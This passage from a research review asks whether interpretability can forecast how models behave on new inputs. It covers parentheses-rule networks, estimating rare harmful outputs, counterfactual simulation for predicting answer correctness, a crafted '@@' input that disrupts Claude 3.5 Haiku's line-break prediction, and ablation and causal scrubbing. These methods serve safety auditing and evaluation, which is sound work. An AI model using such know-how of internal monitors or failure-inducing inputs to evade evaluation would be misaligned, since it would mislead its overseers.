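To test the idea, Li and colleagues needed networks that behaved alike on familiar data and differently on new data. For a string of n parentheses, let o(j) be the number of opening parentheses among the first j symbols and c(j) the number of closing ones. The two rules are:

- **Counting rule:** the string is true if o(n) = c(n).
- **Nesting rule:** the string is true if o(n) = c(n) and, in addition, o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

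As in the earlier example, the rules agree on every training string. All 1,000 new strings satisfy the counting rule but break the nesting rule, so the share that a network labels false measures how closely it follows the nesting rule.

The team trained transformers with one, two or three layers; two or four attention heads per layer; and one of three strengths of weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. They trained each configuration with 15 combinations of random starting weights and data order, for a total of 270 networks. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

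The networks differed widely on the new strings. Sixty-six labelled every string true, and 61 of these had a single layer. Twenty-eight labelled at least 90% of the strings false, though only three labelled them all false. Another eighteen, all with one layer and no weight decay, called a string true if it began with an opening parenthesis, which neither rule predicts. They could not have used this shortcut on familiar data, where it gives the wrong answer for half of the false strings, so no accuracy test on that data could have revealed it. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is a remnant of early training that the networks suppress only on familiar strings.

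### Heads that track nesting

The networks produce their output at a marker after the last parenthesis, so the researchers looked at each head's attention from that marker to each parenthesis. They call a position j a *violation* if more parentheses have closed than opened by that point (o(j) < c(j)). In `())(`, the third symbol is a violation. A string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses breaks the nesting rule exactly when it contains a violation, so a head whose attention differs between violations and other positions might indicate that the network follows the rule.

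A head tracks violations on a string if, for some threshold t, it puts attention of at least t on every violation and less than t on every other position, or the other way round. A *hierarchical head* does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and non-violations. Almost all hierarchical heads are either *violation-detecting*, which means they put more attention on the violations, or *sign-matching*, which means they put more attention on whichever group, violations or non-violations, includes the last symbol. The table applies these definitions to three short strings.

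| String | Violations | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` (familiar: unequal numbers) | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| `)(((` (familiar: unequal numbers) | 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| `())(` (new: equal numbers) | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 4 |

The last symbol of a new string is never a violation, because the numbers are equal by then. A sign-matching head that keeps its pattern will therefore favour the other positions on every new string. Among the networks with hierarchical heads on familiar data, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads and 8% had both.

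The forecast is that a network with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings will follow the nesting rule on new ones. Li and colleagues counted a network as following the rule if it labelled more than half of the new strings false. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the rule (a precision of 0.96). The forecast's recall was 0.68, so it missed about a third of the networks that followed the rule. Some of these may check nesting with almost uniform attention, which earlier theoretical work had shown is possible. No one-layer network had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

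The high precision partly reflects how common the nesting rule was in some groups. All the two-layer networks with the strongest weight decay followed it, so every positive forecast in that group was bound to be right. A better test applies the predictor to networks that were not used to fit it and compares the result with forecasts made without looking inside the networks. The table gives the AUROC for identifying networks in the nesting cluster.

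| Information used | Random held-out networks | Networks with an unseen training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hyperparameters only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Hyperparameters are the choices a developer makes before training, which here are depth, number of heads and weight decay. For the first column, Li and colleagues fitted the predictors on 150 networks and tested them on the other 120, averaging the results over 50 such splits. For the second, they held out all 30 networks that shared one combination of depth and weight decay. They could score only six of the nine combinations, because the other three did not produce networks of both kinds.

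In the first column, anyone who had seen how other networks with the same settings behaved could predict better from the settings alone than from the internal signals. In the second column that advantage disappears, and the internal signals still rank roughly three in four pairs correctly (an AUROC of 0.73). The second column is closer to the situation of a developer who trains a model in a way nobody has tried before, though this result is still far from predicting behaviour within a specified tolerance.

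The predictor in the middle row combined 15 general numbers, such as how much attention falls on the last tenth of a string, and used no notion of nesting. It did slightly better than the hierarchical heads. If forecasts are all that matters, these results give no reason to prefer a concept that people can understand. The heads do have one advantage, which is that a researcher could guess what they would predict before seeing the answers. Li and colleagues present them as a readable example of a broader signal.

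### Do the predictive heads support the rule?

Li and colleagues then tested whether the networks used these patterns by applying the edit described earlier, which spreads every head's attention evenly and barely affects accuracy on familiar strings. Uniform attention is enough in principle to check nesting, so an edited network could still have followed the rule.

On new strings, the edit made networks with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less closely, as one would expect if they relied on these heads, but it made networks with sign-matching heads follow the rule more closely. The results were the same when the team edited one head at a time or replaced each head's attention with its average pattern. The team concludes that a structure can predict a rule while suppressing it, and that predictive value is therefore separate from causal faithfulness.

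This conclusion needs a qualification, because Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings for the forecast but on new strings for the reversal. The two classifications can disagree, and a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar data consistently favoured violations on new data. When the team repeated the ablation analysis in an appendix with heads classified on familiar data, removing the attention patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types of head. Prediction and ablation therefore agree for the heads used in the forecast.

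Heads classified on new strings also predict the nesting rule, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.53. But a researcher who has run a network on the new strings to classify its heads can read its answers directly and no longer needs to predict them. The experiment shows that a correlate of a rule can work against that rule, but not that the successful forecast from familiar data relied on such a correlate.

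The reason sign-matching heads interfere is unclear. The heads are more common in networks trained with weight decay, so Li and colleagues reject the idea that they are left over from early training. They suggest instead that the heads are side effects of learning to nest, or that the heads malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

### English questions

A second experiment is a clearer case of prediction without a demonstrated cause. It uses 79 six-layer transformers that turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" In the training data, the first auxiliary verb was always the auxiliary of the main clause, so a network could succeed by following a rule to move either the first auxiliary or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing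 does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

In 59 of the networks, Li and colleagues found an early head that reliably attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences. The presence of this head predicted the correct rule on new sentences with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. These figures imply that about 45 of the 59 networks with the head (76%) used the correct rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it (40%) and 67% of all the networks. The head is therefore a real but modest predictor, with an AUROC of 0.76 on held-out networks.

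Ablating these heads raised the average probability of the correct question on new sentences by 0.2 percentage points with one method and lowered it by 0.7 with another, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. Accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. Because there is no reversal here, Li and colleagues call the parentheses result a proof of existence rather than a general finding. The heads may play no part in the behaviour, or other parts of the network may take over when they are removed, but the forecast works equally well in both cases.

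Both experiments relied on conditions that are rare in practice. The researchers knew in advance which two rules were possible, and they could train hundreds of networks to check that a pattern correlated with a rule. A company with one large model has neither advantage. Li and colleagues also expect single heads to matter less in larger models, and meaningful patterns to be harder to recognise when nobody knows how the model might generalise. They acknowledge a contrary result from Jing Huang and colleagues, who found that causally important features predicted errors on new data better than other features did.

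### How often will a rare output occur?

The parentheses forecasts say which of two rules a network will follow. A developer may instead know exactly which output to worry about and want to know how often it will occur. Suppose a model gives a disastrous answer to one input in a hundred million. Testers will probably never see it, but a model that handles a billion inputs would produce it about ten times, and more often if the inputs shift towards the bad cases. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the task of estimating

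Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ], with x drawn from D

where D is a specified distribution of inputs, M is the model, and C is a test that returns 1 if the output has the unwanted property.

The experiments estimated the probability that a particular token would be the model's top prediction, using transformers of one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish tokens. The chosen tokens had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs. The estimation methods were allowed only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

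Some methods search for inputs that trigger the output. In *importance sampling*, the researcher draws inputs from a different distribution in which triggers are more common, then weights each hit to correct for the change. A trigger that is 1,000 times more likely under the new distribution counts as 1/1,000 of a hit. The resulting estimate is correct on average, but only if the search finds triggers.

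The other family, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't have to find an input that produces the output. It records activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach the region that produces the output. The main version splits the final activation into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, and assumes they are independent. Suppose the output appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each is this large on one input in 1,000. Both would be this large on about one input in a million, so 65,536 runs would probably contain no example. But the runs would contain about 65 large values of each part. Pairing every a with every b gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial activations, and roughly one in a million of them will produce the output.

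In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better of the two. They still thought that using a model's internals might be necessary in harder cases. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. Searching for such an input is hopeless, but someone who understands that the outputs behave like random numbers can still estimate the probability of any one of them.

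The ranking also depends on how one scores the estimates. Wu and Hilton's main score, for a true probability p and an estimate q, was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. An estimate of zero has no finite loss, so they first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They show on the same benchmark that the searches for triggers often return zero for the rarest tokens, while the pairing method tends to overestimate because uncorrelated parts need not be independent.

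Parulekar and Liu propose another method that works on activations. It reaches the rare event in stages, each fairly likely given the one before, so six stages with a probability of one in ten each give a probability of one in a million. It did better than the pairing method on the one-layer and four-layer models under scores that treat errors in both directions about equally. The pairing method did better under scores that penalise underestimates severely, because it is biased upward. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer that bias, but someone who has to follow up every alarm might not.

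Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single tokens from small models are very different from the outputs that worry developers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a chat model gives harmful full-length answers. They sample from a copy of the model steered towards harm and correct for the difference, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original. The steering is an intervention used to predict how the unedited model behaves. Other forecasts don't use internals. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from how readily each query in a small test set elicits the behaviour, assuming that future queries will resemble past ones. Methods based on internals have to improve on such forecasts to justify the extra work.

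### Estimates that need no samples

Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center, which has turned this kind of forecast into a general test of understanding. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of an alarm that goes off only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. A tester who doesn't know this structure would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate how often the alarm goes off. A tester who knows it can estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about three million samples in total, and then multiply the results.

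The organisation conjectures that something similar is possible for every network. Sampling a network 1/ε² times gives an estimate whose expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. According to the organisation's *matching sampling principle*, every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm match that accuracy in about the same time by reasoning from the network's structure. In the first version of the principle, the explanation could just contain the answer, so the final version requires good estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton presents the principle as a formal definition for mechanistic interpretability.

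This standard differs from simulatability because no person has to understand the explanation, which may be as large and opaque as the network as long as an algorithm can use it. It also differs from Li and colleagues' correlations because an estimate has to follow from how the network works. A pattern that merely accompanies the behaviour in other networks would not qualify. A researcher who aims for prediction therefore need not ignore mechanisms.

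A unit's average output can be estimated without samples. Suppose the unit outputs max(0, z), where z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, while an average over 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.06. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to whole networks. Starting from the distribution of the inputs, the method calculates layer by layer how the weights change the means, the correlations and further measures of the distribution's shape.

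Tests of the method used simple layered networks with random weights. With 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error around 10 to 100 times lower than sampling with the same compute. They did especially well on rare events. With enough compute for about 5,700 samples, their relative error stayed below 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000, which sampling would almost certainly have missed. With eight hidden layers, however, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

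The general approach dates from 2022, but according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, its researchers discovered the details that made it accurate only after adopting the goal of beating sampling. That is some evidence that a demanding forecasting goal can guide research on mechanisms. The accuracy guarantees, however, cover only networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Training gives the weights structure that the method doesn't represent. Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator for trained networks will need a record of the training process to find that structure, and leave this to future work.

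### Forecasts as a test of interpretations

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They argue that interpretability could supplement benchmarks, which measure a model's performance on a fixed set of inputs, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They value causal methods as a source of falsifiable claims, but object that many interventions change several behaviours at once, work on some inputs and fail on similar ones, or leave several explanations possible.

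Their main example shows what a prediction can add. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a grammatical gender for the doctor. Suppose that in its training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and that a certain neuron determines whether the model chooses the masculine article "el". The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession and is biased. Or it might detect men, in which case it is doing nothing wrong. Forcing the neuron on or off would change the article in either case, so this intervention can't show which one the neuron detects. Testing the model on a sentence about a male nurse can, because the neuron should stay inactive if it detects doctors and fire if it detects men.

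Lee and colleagues then imagine that nobody has thought of gender bias in translation. A researcher who studies the model on its training data might notice that its directions for gender and profession are entangled. This would suggest that the model will fail when a person's gender differs from the one it associates with their profession, and the researcher could write sentences about female doctors to check. The interpretation would lead to a new test, whereas benchmarks cover only failures that somebody has already thought of.

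The paper proposes this but reports no experiment in which it works. A researcher would first have to define "entangled" precisely. Lee and colleagues list several candidate definitions, such as the angle between two subspaces, and point out that each implies a different prediction about new inputs. A direction that represents gender in familiar sentences might also represent something else in unfamiliar ones, in which case the forecast would fail for the same reason an edit would.

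They rate four families of methods against their three standards, and none meets them all. Probing comes closest, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. Sparse autoencoders get a "maybe" for prediction, and attention patterns get a "no" on all three. These ratings are judgements, and the rating for attention patterns is in some tension with Li and colleagues' results, which came from attention patterns, although in small networks with known rules. Li and colleagues also point to a case where prediction and causal analysis worked together. Gurnee and colleagues inspected a model's attention patterns, proposed a specific way it should fail, and checked their causal explanation by building a visual illusion for the model.

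## Are causally important features better predictors?

In the three-unit network, unit A had the most influence on the output and was the only unit whose probe kept working on shifted data. The example guaranteed this because the shift didn't change unit A. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) argues that something similar holds in real language models. A feature can accompany correct answers on familiar inputs for many reasons, and a change of wording or language may break the link. But if the model uses the feature to reach its answer, the feature should keep predicting whether the answer is correct as long as the model solves the task the same way.

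They tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. The predictor observes the model as it answers an unfamiliar prompt and predicts whether the answer is right. Of the five tasks, two have a known algorithm: the indirect-object task described earlier, and deciding whether a price lies between two limits. Two others mostly test knowledge, either of which country a city is in or of the answers to multiple-choice exam questions. In the fifth, the model is told to pretend it knows nothing about Harry Potter, and an answer counts as correct if it reveals nothing about the books.

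Each task had two kinds of shift, such as Chinese names, typos or an extra answer option that states which option is correct. The team picked shifts that make the model worse at the task without changing how it should be solved. Chinese names, for example, lowered accuracy on the indirect-object task from 98% to 83%.

### Copying a value from a new prompt into familiar ones

Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, starts from an algorithm that earlier research has proposed and checked. For indirect objects, the algorithm works out whether the name that occurs only once came first or second, then outputs the name in that position. The position is the key variable. The method goes like this:

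1. Collect familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, and use distributed alignment search on pairs of them to find the subspace that carries the position.
2. Run the model on the new prompt. Suppose Su Shi and Du Fu are at work and Du Fu gives something away. The model answers "Su Shi", the first name. Save the contents of the subspace.
3. Run the model on a familiar prompt in which Anna and Ben are at work and Anna gives something away. The model would normally answer "Ben", the second name. Overwrite the subspace with the saved contents. If they encode "first", the answer should change to "Anna".
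4. Repeat this with other familiar prompts. The score is the share of runs that give the expected answer.

If nine runs out of ten give the expected answer, the new prompt has produced a clear value that later layers can use, and the model's answer to it is probably right. If only half do, the model probably reached its answer in some other way. Let v be the saved value and B everything outside the subspace. The score then estimates

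P(y | v) = E_B[ P(y | v, B) ]

where the average runs over the familiar prompts. Since the researcher forces v and draws B separately, this is the p(y | do(h)) of the first section, with a value of h taken from an unfamiliar input.

In this example the expected answer comes from the model's own output, so the method can be used without knowing the right answer to the new prompt. However, it would miss a mistake in which the model firmly encodes the wrong position and then names the person in that position.

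*Value probing* uses the same subspace without intervening again. It trains a classifier to predict the variable's value ("first" or "second") from the subspace, using only prompts that the model got right. The score for a new prompt is the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any value. An ordinary correctness probe is trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it requires examples of both. A developer whose model rarely fails may not have enough wrong answers to train one.

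Counterfactual simulation takes a lot of computing power. If an answer takes N forward passes, one for each token, and the researcher copies the value into K familiar prompts, the prediction takes N × K passes, or 80 for five tokens and 16 prompts. A confidence score, based on the probability the model assigns to its own answer, takes only the five passes needed to produce the answer, and value probing takes about half as many. Huang and colleagues did not run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because they lacked the computing power.

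### Ten shifts

Counterfactual simulation made the best predictions on eight of the ten shifts, with an average gain of 13.84% in AUROC over earlier baselines. The table shows seven of these shifts. The confidence column gives the best result from four versions of the score, and the two probe columns give results for the same kind of correctness probe at different places in the model.

| Task and shift | Confidence | Probe at last token of prompt | Probe at causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
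|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Price limits, other currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Country of a city, other language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| Country of a city, misleading examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |
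| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |

The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence scores seems to grow with the size of the shift. In one version of the city task, the prompt contains two worked examples from the same country, which can lead the model to repeat that country's name. Examples from Vietnam lower the model's accuracy only from 90% to 89%, and the best confidence score does as well as counterfactual simulation, at 0.933 against 0.932. Examples from Suriname lower the model's accuracy to 72%, and the best confidence score falls to 0.739 while counterfactual simulation stays at 0.931.

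Confidence scores were clearly better predictors on the longer Harry Potter passages, but this shift only lowered the model's accuracy from 97% to 96%. The version of the score that did best there uses only the tokens that contain the answer. When the question was reworded, that version was at chance (0.491) and a different one did best, so a developer could not have known in advance which to use. Confidence also did slightly better on familiar multiple-choice questions, by 0.810 to 0.785. The team's explanation is that exam questions on law and algebra share little except their format, so the known algorithm covers only the choice of an option.

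The score for counterfactual simulation also depends on how the researcher reads the outputs. When prices are in another currency, it reaches 0.856 if the researcher extracts a yes or no from each output, but only 0.624, about the same as confidence, if the researcher uses the probabilities of the first tokens. Some of the gain therefore depends on knowing what form an answer takes.

### Is it the feature or the method?

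Counterfactual simulation uses a known algorithm and many extra runs of the model as well as a causal feature, so the two probe columns are a fairer test of the feature alone. On familiar inputs, the probe at the causal variable and the probe at the last token do equally well on the price task (0.955 each) and the city task (0.895 each). On all four shifts of these two tasks, the probe at the causal variable does better, by 0.02 to 0.10. Since the kind of probe and the starting accuracy are the same, this is good evidence that causal role itself helps, though the effect is much smaller than the headline results suggest. The last token may also lie on the path from the causal variable to the answer, so it may not be a purely non-causal comparison. For multiple choice and Harry Potter, the causal variable is at the last token, so the two columns are nearly identical.

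However, when Huang and colleagues reworded the indirect-object prompt, a probe on background variables, which the algorithm treats as irrelevant, outperformed the probe at the causal variable, scoring 0.749 against 0.665. The paper's statement that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour is therefore stronger than its own data support.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) repeats the test on computer code. Two models wrote programs and then answered yes or no to whether each program was correct. The predictors had to judge whether this answer could be trusted. The table gives the predictors' AUROC within one programming language and after a switch to another.

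| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder-30B, same language | New language | gpt-oss-20b, same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe on a whole layer | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the three internal methods score about the same at first, but the scores of the two causal ones fall much less after a shift. The value probe beats the best non-causal method by an average of 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021). For gpt-oss, neither causal method is significantly ahead. Moving from competitive programming to a benchmark of more practical tasks was harder still. The causal methods for Qwen3-Coder fell below 0.5, while confidence scored 0.552. The causal methods also had no advantage at predicting whether the program itself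 was correct. The result therefore carries over to code for only one of the two models, one kind of shift and one of the two prediction targets.

For Qwen3-Coder, Campos and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from the subspace's small size. Random subspaces with the same six dimensions scored between 0.48 and 0.61 on new languages, while the learned one scored 0.70 to 0.75, so size alone does not explain the gain. Reading the subspace also worked as well as intervening through it. A researcher may therefore need interventions to find the feature, but can then predict by observation alone, using no more compute than an ordinary probe.

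Another method predicts whether an answer is wrong by intervening on the run that produced it. In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) steer a model in small steps along the direction of the concept it seems about to express and record the smallest push that changes its answer. On one set of trivia questions, changing Llama-3.1-8B's answer took an average push of 15% of the activation's length when the answer was correct and 5% when it was wrong. As a predictor of errors, the size of the push had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.75 across three models and five datasets. Answers that change more easily are thus more often wrong, but these figures don't come from a comparison between familiar and shifted inputs.

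### Features that control the answer and predict badly

If features are predictive because of their causal role, a better causal account should give better predictions. Huang and colleagues tested this by comparing interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of exchanges after which the model answers as the algorithm implies, with AUROC on familiar inputs. The two rose together across layers and subspace sizes. A subspace that captures only part of the variable is a poor basis for judging whether the model computed that variable properly.

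The relation disappears near an IIA of 1. Some subspaces in earlier layers control the answer almost perfectly but poorly predict whether it is correct. According to the paper, this is probably because the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is correct.

Suppose a model adds two prices and then checks whether the total is within a budget. It always adds correctly, but the check goes wrong one time in ten. Exchanging the total between two runs that the model got right changes the answer exactly as the algorithm implies, so IIA is 1. But because the total is also correct in the failed runs, a value probe on it would have the same confidence whether the answer was right or wrong, and its AUROC for predicting errors would be 0.5. A researcher would have to examine the check to predict the errors. IIA doesn't reveal this problem because the exchanges use only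 inputs that the model answered correctly.

Campos and colleagues found the same mismatch in gpt-oss, but in later layers. The subspace there controlled the verdict in 91% to 95% of exchanges, but a value probe on it scored 0.52 to 0.58 on new languages, no better than a probe on a random subspace. In two earlier layers, control was much weaker (54% to 64%) but prediction was better (0.56 to 0.68). A late layer may carry the decision the model has already made, right or wrong. In Qwen3-Coder, however, layers with an IIA of 0.95 remained informative, so depth alone doesn't explain the mismatch. Both teams give similar advice, that a researcher who has several features with high IIA should choose among them by testing how well they predict.

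A feature can also predict broadly and have little useful effect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in several domains, including logic, fiction and ethics. They found directions that worked across all the domains and others that worked in only one. Steering along the narrow directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, whereas steering along the general direction slightly lowered it. But the team found the general direction by training on all the domains together, so its success at prediction across them does not show that it would work in a new domain.

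### Building an input that misleads the model

The studies so far predict whether a model's answer is right. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) instead used a causal account to work out what kind of input would make a model fail. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only a sequence of tokens, so it cannot see when a line is full. It has to count the characters already in the line, compare that count with the length of earlier lines and determine whether the next word fits.

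In the main example, lines can hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which would not fit, so the model should start a new line. The average activations for different character counts form a twisting curve in a six-dimensional subspace. A linear probe can still predict the count almost perfectly from an early layer (R² = 0.985), so the probe's accuracy does not show that the model stores the count along a straight line. Removing the six-dimensional subspace worsened the model's predictions mainly at line breaks. Replacing the activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

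The attention heads that help with counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one, where the count starts. In git diffs, which list changes to computer code, some of these heads also attend to the string "@@", where a count might sensibly start. This suggested that "@@" in the middle of ordinary prose would disrupt the model's estimate of the line's length.

When "@@" was inserted into the prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to the string as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. In a further test of 180 different character pairs, most moderately lowered the probability of a new line from its original 0.79 but left it the most likely continuation. A few pairs, mostly symbols from computer code, severely disrupted the prediction. The pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away from the line break also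 tended to disrupt the prediction more. Inserting "@@" also led the model to answer wrongly when asked directly which of two lines was shorter.

This is a successful prediction about an unedited model on a new kind of input, which is what Li and colleagues ask of interpretability. It required both the causal account, which showed which heads to watch, and observation of those heads in other texts, which suggested the string. An accurate probe for the character count would not have suggested it. However, the test of 180 pairs used a single prompt, and it doesn't show whether heads with no role in counting would have predicted the damage equally well.

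### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Li and colleagues contrast their attention patterns, which predicted a network's rule but had not been shown to play a causal role, with the results of Huang and colleagues. They take the difference as a warning that some causal experiments mislead researchers about which structures are predictive, but the two teams studied different problems.

| | Huang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
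|---|---|---|
| What they predict | Whether one answer is correct | Which rule a whole network follows |
| What varies | The prompts, for mostly one model | The networks, 270 in the main experiment |
| What they know beforehand | An algorithm and the place of its key variable | Two possible rules, but no tested mechanism |
| What the predictor observes | The model's activations on the new prompt | Attention on familiar inputs only |

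The last row matters for any practical use because counterfactual simulation checks an answer the model has already given, so it could flag suspect answers in a running system. The attention patterns give a forecast before the network has seen any unfamiliar input. This is a harder task, which partly explains the lower scores.

The two findings about causes are also compatible, because causal features can usually predict better after a shift even if other features predict too.

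The second row may explain why features without a causal role predicted so much better in one setting than in the other. When the inputs vary, such a feature is linked to the answer through something in the input, as unit B was in the three-unit network, and new inputs can break that link. When the networks vary, the feature and the rule are linked through training. New inputs don't change how a network was trained, so this link should weaken only when the training changes. The parentheses networks are consistent with this explanation, since forecasts from their hierarchical heads got worse for unseen combinations of training settings, but neither team set out to test it.

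### An experiment that could decide

To isolate the effect of causal role, a study would have to hold everything else fixed. It could start with a large set of networks like the parentheses ones. In each network, the researchers would look for two features that predict the behaviour equally well on familiar inputs, one with a strong effect under patching and one with none. They would use the same number of dimensions, kind of probe and training examples for both. Before looking at any results, they would record forecasts based on each feature for new inputs to the same networks and, separately, for networks trained in new ways.

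If the two features started out equally predictive but the causal one predicted better on new inputs, its causal role would be the best explanation. If they still predicted equally well, the gains from counterfactual simulation would more likely come from the known algorithm and the extra runs. If the causal feature predicted better on new inputs but not on new networks, both teams would be right about their own problem. The researchers would also have to repeat the patching on the new inputs, because in the parentheses networks, effects on familiar strings poorly predicted effects on unfamiliar ones.

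A competition at the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference supplies part of this design. In the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), entrants receive a mathematical olympiad problem, a model that solves it and a way of varying the problem, such as changing its numbers, and must predict whether the model will also solve most of the variants. The organisers planned to include at least eight models and 180 problems, so that both models and inputs vary. In their trial with one model, a probe on the last token of the problem was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence as it reasoned was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But entrants may use any signal, including plain token probabilities. A winning entry would therefore show that the forecast is possible, but the organisers would still have to compare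 matched causal and non-causal features to find out whether causal role contributed to its accuracy.

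## Does an edited network still show how the normal one works?

Researchers edit a network to test whether a feature has a causal role, then use the result to explain the unedited network. This assumes that later layers treat an edited state much as they treat ordinary ones. But in training, those layers received only activations that real inputs produce, and an edit can give them activations that no real input would. The parentheses networks already gave a reason for caution, since the effects of ablation on familiar strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effects on new ones.

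### Three ways to remove a part

A researcher who ablates part of a network has to replace its activation with some other value. Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice of value strongly affects which parts appear to matter. Suppose a unit's activation is 3 on half of all inputs and 5 on the other half. *Zero ablation* sets it to 0, *mean ablation* sets it to its average of 4, and *resample ablation* sets it to its value on another randomly chosen input, which is either 3 or 5.

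| Ablation | New value | What it preserves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | None of the unit's usual values | Later layers may never have received a zero here |
| Mean | 4 | The unit's average | The average may never occur either, and all variation is gone |
| Resample | 3 or 5 | The unit's values and how often each occurs | The value may not fit the rest of the activations, and results vary from draw to draw |

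In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued for resampling over zeros and averages, because those take the network outside its normal range in an arbitrary way, which can distort the results in either direction. Suppose a model predicts a number, and setting a certain module to its mean raises the predictions, even on data where the module is irrelevant. If the model usually guesses too high on that data, the edit increases the error, so the module seems to help. If the model usually guesses too low, the edit reduces the error, so the module seems to do harm.

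They also objected that a constant removes variation the model may depend on. In their example, a model normally uses modules 1 and 2, but its developers switched modules off at random during training (*dropout*), so it learned to use module 3 whenever module 2 is off. Zeroing module 2 therefore activates module 3, and module 2 appears to do nothing. Resampling leaves module 2 active but gives it the wrong information, so performance drops.

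### Causal scrubbing

The Redwood researchers turned resampling into a general test of explanations called *causal scrubbing*. If part of a network only checks whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, then replacing its activation on one string that does with its activation on another should not hurt the network's performance. An explanation of a whole network implies that many such replacements are harmless. Causal scrubbing makes them all at once and measures how much worse the network performs.

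A hypothetical network labels strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The proposed explanation is that part P compares the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, part Q checks that no parenthesis closes before one has opened, the output combines the two results, and part R is irrelevant.

1. Draw a string from the dataset, such as `(())`, which passes both checks.
2. For P, draw another string at random from those with equal numbers, and use P's activation on that string.
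3. For Q, draw a string from those that pass Q's check, such as `(()`, and use Q's activation on it.
4. For R, draw any string at all.
5. If the explanation also says how P reaches its result, treat the parts that feed P in the same way, each with a new string that agrees on whatever that part is supposed to compute.
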